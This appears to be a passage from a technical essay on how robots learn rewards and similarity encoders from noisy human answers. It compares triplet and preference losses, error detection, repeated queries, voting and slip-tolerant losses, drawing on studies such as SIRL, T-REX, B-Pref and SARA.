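$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=2(A-P)-2(A-N)=2(N-P),$$

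which here is $2(1-6)=-10$, so training moves video 1 towards video 3. With a margin of 0.5, the correct answer would not have moved anything, because its inequalities already hold.

When a preference answer is wrong, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores equals the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so it is at most 1.

| Distance between $P$ and $N$, or score lead of the better trajectory | Push on the anchor, triplet loss | Push on the score gap, Bradley–Terry |
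|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.99995 |

The two columns can't be compared directly, because one is about positions and the other about scores, so they don't show that a slip does more damage to an encoder trained on similarity. A comparison requires the gradients that both slips produce on the encoder's weights. In the two-weight mug encoder, with both weights at 1, mistakenly pairing videos 1 and 3 gives a gradient of 30.5 on the height weight $a$. If a user who wants the mug low chooses video 3 over video 1 by mistake, the gradient on $a$ is 3.4 when the reward weight on height is −1, but 35 when it is −10. Both rewards rank every pair by height in the same order, so which slip looks worse depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward.

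The triplet loss is also less fragile than the table suggests when people answer the same question repeatedly. Let $m=d(A,N)-d(A,P)$, where $P$ is the video that most people choose as more like the anchor. Each answer that the encoder doesn't yet satisfy contributes a gradient of magnitude 1 with respect to $m$, however far apart the videos are. The majority answer therefore determines the result, and the average loss is lowest where $m$ equals the margin whether 15% or 40% of the answers are wrong. Under Bradley–Terry, the score gap settles at 1.73 with 15% errors and 0.41 with 40%, so noisier answers produce a smaller difference in reward.

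SIRL hardly benefits from averaging over repeated answers, because its questions are drawn at random and almost never recur. Only answers about other trajectories can offset a mistaken answer, because they train the same encoder weights.

The direction of a mistaken answer matters as well as its size. Pairing videos 1 and 3 makes the two-weight encoder less sensitive to height and more sensitive to colour, the opposite of what it should learn. The mistaken preference for video 3 makes the reward depend less on height. It would also make the reward depend on colour if the mugs had different colours, but both are red.

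RAPL tolerates some mistakes that would badly distort a directly trained reward. If a user misreads the instructions and ranks the videos 3, 2, 1 instead of 1, 2, 3, direct reward prediction learns from three wrong pairs. RAPL learns that $d(3,2)<d(3,1)$, which is true, and uses its demonstrations to determine which end of the ranking is preferred. Swapping videos 1 and 2 is also harmless here, but swapping 2 and 3 is harmful because RAPL then requires one low mug to be closer to the highest mug than to the other low mug.

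### Finding contradictions

A user who prefers trajectory 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 has given a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. If each answer is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, three such answers form a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$. That is about 13% when $p$ is 15%, and 25% when the user is guessing. We can't tell from a cycle which answer to discard, and there may be no mistake, since Rajaram and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's preferences were not transitive. A full ranking hides this kind of inconsistency because it cannot contain a cycle.

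Similarity answers can form cycles if each question has an anchor. Suppose a user says that $A$ is more like $B$ than $C$, that $C$ is more like $A$ than $B$, and that $B$ is more like $C$ than $A$. Together, these answers require

$$d(A,B)<d(A,C)<d(B,C)<d(A,B),$$

which is impossible. A single odd-one-out answer can't contradict itself in this way, but three answers about four videos can. A user might pair $A$ with $B$ when the third video is $C$, $A$ with $C$ when it is $D$, and $A$ with $D$ when it is $B$.

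The robot can find such cycles only if it shows the same pair of videos in more than one triplet. With 1,000 triplets drawn at random from 10,000 trajectories, the expected number of times two triplets share a pair is about 0.09. With SIRL's random queries, there is therefore almost no chance of detecting contradictions, and a designer who wants to check consistency would have to choose triplets that overlap.

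Repeating a question is simpler. With 15% errors, a user gives two different answers to a repeated preference query about 25% of the time. For a similarity query the figure is 27%, if the errors are split evenly between the two wrong answers. A handful of repeats gives only a rough estimate, because 15 matching answers out of 20 are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 51% to 91%. The pattern of disagreement can still help to identify its cause:

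| Cause | Likely pattern |
|---|---|
| Near-tie | Repeats differ mostly when the videos are close |
| Slip | Repeats also differ on easy questions |
| Changed criterion | Early answers fit together, as do late ones, but the two sets conflict |
| Misleading view | Repeats agree until the camera moves |
| Disagreement between people | Each person's repeats agree, but people differ |

Repeats should therefore come some time apart, with the videos in a different order and, for some of them, from a different camera angle.

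### Asking the same question three times

If each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, a majority vote over three independent answers is wrong only when at least two of them are:

$$3(0.15)^2(0.85)+(0.15)^3=0.061.$$

Taking the majority of three answers lowers the error rate to about 6% but requires three times as many answers. A similarity query has three possible answers, so the vote can also fail to produce a majority. With the same 15% error rate, the majority is wrong 3.2% of the time and there is no majority 2.9% of the time.

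The robot can ask fewer questions by asking a third time only if the first two answers differ. For preferences, this gives the same result with an average of 2.26 questions instead of three.

Asking new questions is often a better use of the user's time than repeating one. A preference answer with a 15% error rate carries at most 0.39 bits, so three different questions can provide up to 1.17 bits, compared with 0.67 from a majority vote over three answers to the same question. Voting makes more sense when the training method can't handle wrong answers, or when the robot needs a few reliable answers to check an encoder it has already trained.

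Voting also can't remove an error that people share. For T-REX's Atari games, Brown and colleagues collected six online answers for each pair of recordings and used the most common one, leaving out pairs where the vote was tied or the most common answer was "not sure". The remaining answers matched the true game scores in only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. If each worker had independently been wrong 15% of the time, fewer than 1% of these votes would have been wrong. Either workers were much less accurate than that, or many made the same mistake, perhaps because a recording that looks skilful can have a lower score. T-REX nevertheless did better than the recordings in five of the eight games.

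### How much noise the methods withstand

People often disagree about which of three items is the odd one out. Hebart and colleagues showed each of 1,000 sets of three object photographs to about 25 people. Always predicting the most common answer for a set would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The remaining third of answers includes close calls and real differences between people as well as mistakes.

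Their project could still recover clear dimensions because it had so many answers. *Core dimensions of human material perception* likewise uses over 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs, an average of about 9,000 per photograph. In SIRL's larger simulation, most of the 10,000 trajectories never appeared in a query. The success of the photograph studies is therefore weak evidence that a robot's encoder could tolerate the same level of disagreement.

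In the SIRL user study, rewards became slightly more accurate when a program replaced the participants' preferences, and Bobu and colleagues conclude that the noise in human answers can be substantial. But part of the improvement may come from the test, because the program also supplied the test answers. If 15% of test answers are wrong, even a perfect reward scores only 85%, and any difference in accuracy between two encoders shrinks by 30%. Noise in the test could therefore explain part of the gap between SIRL's results with simulated users and with people.

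Most controlled experiments with noise concern preferences. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by sorting recordings of the robot correctly and then randomly swapping neighbours. T-REX was fairly robust until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The swaps mainly mix up recordings of similar quality, so they resemble errors on near-ties more than slips.

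*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulates teachers with different weaknesses, because testing every new algorithm on real people would be too slow. One teacher makes more mistakes when two clips have similar rewards, and another answers a fixed share of questions wrongly, however easy they are. Others skip questions, declare ties or give too much weight to the end of a clip.

Cao and colleagues used the first two of these teachers while training a simulated arm to press a button. They compared standard preference learning with their own method, which starts from a rough reward and uses the preferences only to correct it. With the teacher that gives wrong answers at a fixed rate, the success rates were:

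| Method | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| With a hand-written starting reward | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| With a starting reward from a language model | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| With a starting reward from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

A robot trained on the true reward succeeded every time. Cao and colleagues don't give a noise-free result for the first row in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the failure at 10% is due to noise. Every method did much worse, though, when noise rose from 10% to 15%. Preferences alone led to 71.8% success with the teacher that errs mostly on close pairs, but that test used a different algorithm and shorter training. The starting reward helps because the robot can fall back on it. It is less useful for personal wishes, such as how far the mug should stay from the laptop, unless the reward already includes them.

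Tien and colleagues found similar damage when just under 3% of pairs had wrong labels, a far smaller share than in the Hopper test. The tasks and the errors both differ, so no single percentage marks the limit of what preference learning can tolerate.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* introduces SARA, which tries to avoid the problem by ignoring which trajectory was preferred to which. It puts all the preferred trajectories in one set and all the rejected ones in another. An encoder turns random halves of each set into single embeddings, and training pulls the embeddings of the two preferred halves together and pushes them away from those of the rejected halves. The robot's reward is the similarity between the embedding of its current behaviour and that of the whole preferred set.

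A simple average shows why this can help. If a fraction $p$ of the labels are wrong, the two sets exchange some of their members, and the difference between their averages keeps its direction but shrinks to $1-2p$ times its original size. With 20% errors, 60% of the difference remains, but with 40% errors, only 20% does.

SARA's results are consistent with this. Rajaram and colleagues took preferences from real people on simulated control tasks and reversed 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of them. The people also made mistakes of their own, so the real error rates were higher than these. Robots trained with SARA performed about equally well up to 20%, while some rival methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets. At 40%, every method got worse. SARA's overall lead was statistically significant across 24 combinations of task and condition, but results for the same task at different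 error rates are not independent, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence.

Breaking up the pairs can put behaviours in the preferred set that are far from what the user wants. For example, if a user prefers a mug at 35 cm to one at 40 cm, SARA adds the one at 35 cm to the preferred set, even if the user would like it at 5 cm. Despite its name, SARA also doesn't use people's judgements of which behaviours are similar, so its encoder is as specific to one task as any other trained on preferences.

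As of October 2026, no published study appears to add equal noise to similarity and preference answers and compare the resulting encoders. Making 15% of each kind wrong would be a start, but it would favor similarity answers, which would keep up to 0.83 of their 1.58 bits of information, while preferences would keep only 0.39 of one bit. A fairer test would add the same random error to the heights and distances that a simulated user perceives, and have the user answer both kinds of query from those values. Close questions would then produce more mistakes than easy ones.

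### What to do with doubtful answers

A "can't tell" option keeps users from having to guess. For a similarity query, training can use that answer as evidence that the three distances are about equal. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang et al., 2025) offered a tie option when collecting 8,749 comparisons of robot videos, but left the ties out of its scores. That is reasonable for ranking robots, but for training an encoder it discards evidence that two behaviours are alike.

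*CLARIFY* (2025) uses this evidence to train an embedding that keeps clips far apart if people could choose between them easily and close together if they could not. It then picks new questions from clips that are far apart. With a simulated teacher that skips unclear questions, 47% to 76% of its queries were clear enough to answer, depending on the task, and it produced more answerable queries than the rival methods. But like "no preference", a "can't tell" may reflect only what the user wants that day. An embedding trained on such answers could fail to encode distance from the laptop, so the method suits an encoder for one task better than one for many. Avoiding close questions also rules out those that could set a tighter limit on how much colour matters.

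Bobu and colleagues suggest using the time a person takes to answer a triplet as a measure of confidence. Results from a simpler task offer some support. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people searched for a picture of one object among pictures of another. They took longer when the two objects looked alike, and the average times of one half of the group correlated at 0.91 with those of the other half.

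A robot could give slow answers less weight in the loss, after adjusting for each user's usual speed and the length of the clips. However, judging robot videos takes much longer than spotting an odd picture. A slow answer may come from a careful user who replayed the clip, or from a difficult trade-off between height and distance, which is where the encoder most needs guidance. Repeating the questions that got slow answers would be safer than ignoring those answers.

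The loss itself can also allow for slips. For three videos, a probabilistic version of the triplet loss gives the answer "$A$ and $B$" the probability

$$P=(1-\varepsilon)\frac{e^{-d(A,B)}}{e^{-d(A,B)}+e^{-d(A,C)}+e^{-d(B,C)}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{3},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of answers that the user gives at random. Using probabilities is not enough by itself. With $\varepsilon=0$ and squared distances, the slip about videos 1 and 3 pushes video 1 just as hard as the triplet loss with one anchor did. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the push almost disappears, because a slip becomes a far more plausible explanation than such a large error in the encoder. The same change works for preferences, with $\varepsilon/2$ as the last term. When the better trajectory leads by 5 points, it reduces the push from a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.11.

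An encoder is often wrong at the start of training, so a high $\varepsilon$ would make the loss discount correct answers as slips. It is better to start with $\varepsilon$ near zero, or with an ordinary triplet loss, and raise $\varepsilon$ once the encoder predicts most answers correctly. Repeating easy questions can help estimate how high it should go.

Slips are also easier to prevent than the other causes. Jangir and colleagues accepted only people who answered at least eight of ten easy comparisons correctly, which someone choosing at random between two videos would do about 5% of the time. They also found that requiring a written reason made answers more accurate, but they don't say by how much. Neither measure helps when the view is misleading. In that case, the robot can show each trajectory from two angles, or at least keep the interface the same throughout. Participants in the virtual-reality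 study felt more confident with a headset, but the study had no independent measure of which answers were right.

None of these remedies is appropriate when people really disagree. If one group compares mugs by colour and another by height, a pooled triplet loss tends to follow the larger group, and $\varepsilon$ worsens this by treating the smaller group's answers as mistakes. Different preferences only require different reward functions, but different similarity judgements may require separate encoders, each trained on less data. If the ten SIRL participants had fallen into two equal groups, each encoder would have had 500 answers, about the number at which SIRL began to outperform the other methods in the larger simulation.

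An option that needs fewer resources is one shared encoder with a separate set of weights on its dimensions for each group. The encoder would keep both height and colour, and each group's weights would determine how much each counts towards similarity. Some users would have a feature they don't need, but that does less harm than losing a useful one. Before splitting people into groups, the designer should check that each person agrees with their own earlier answers more often than with other people's.
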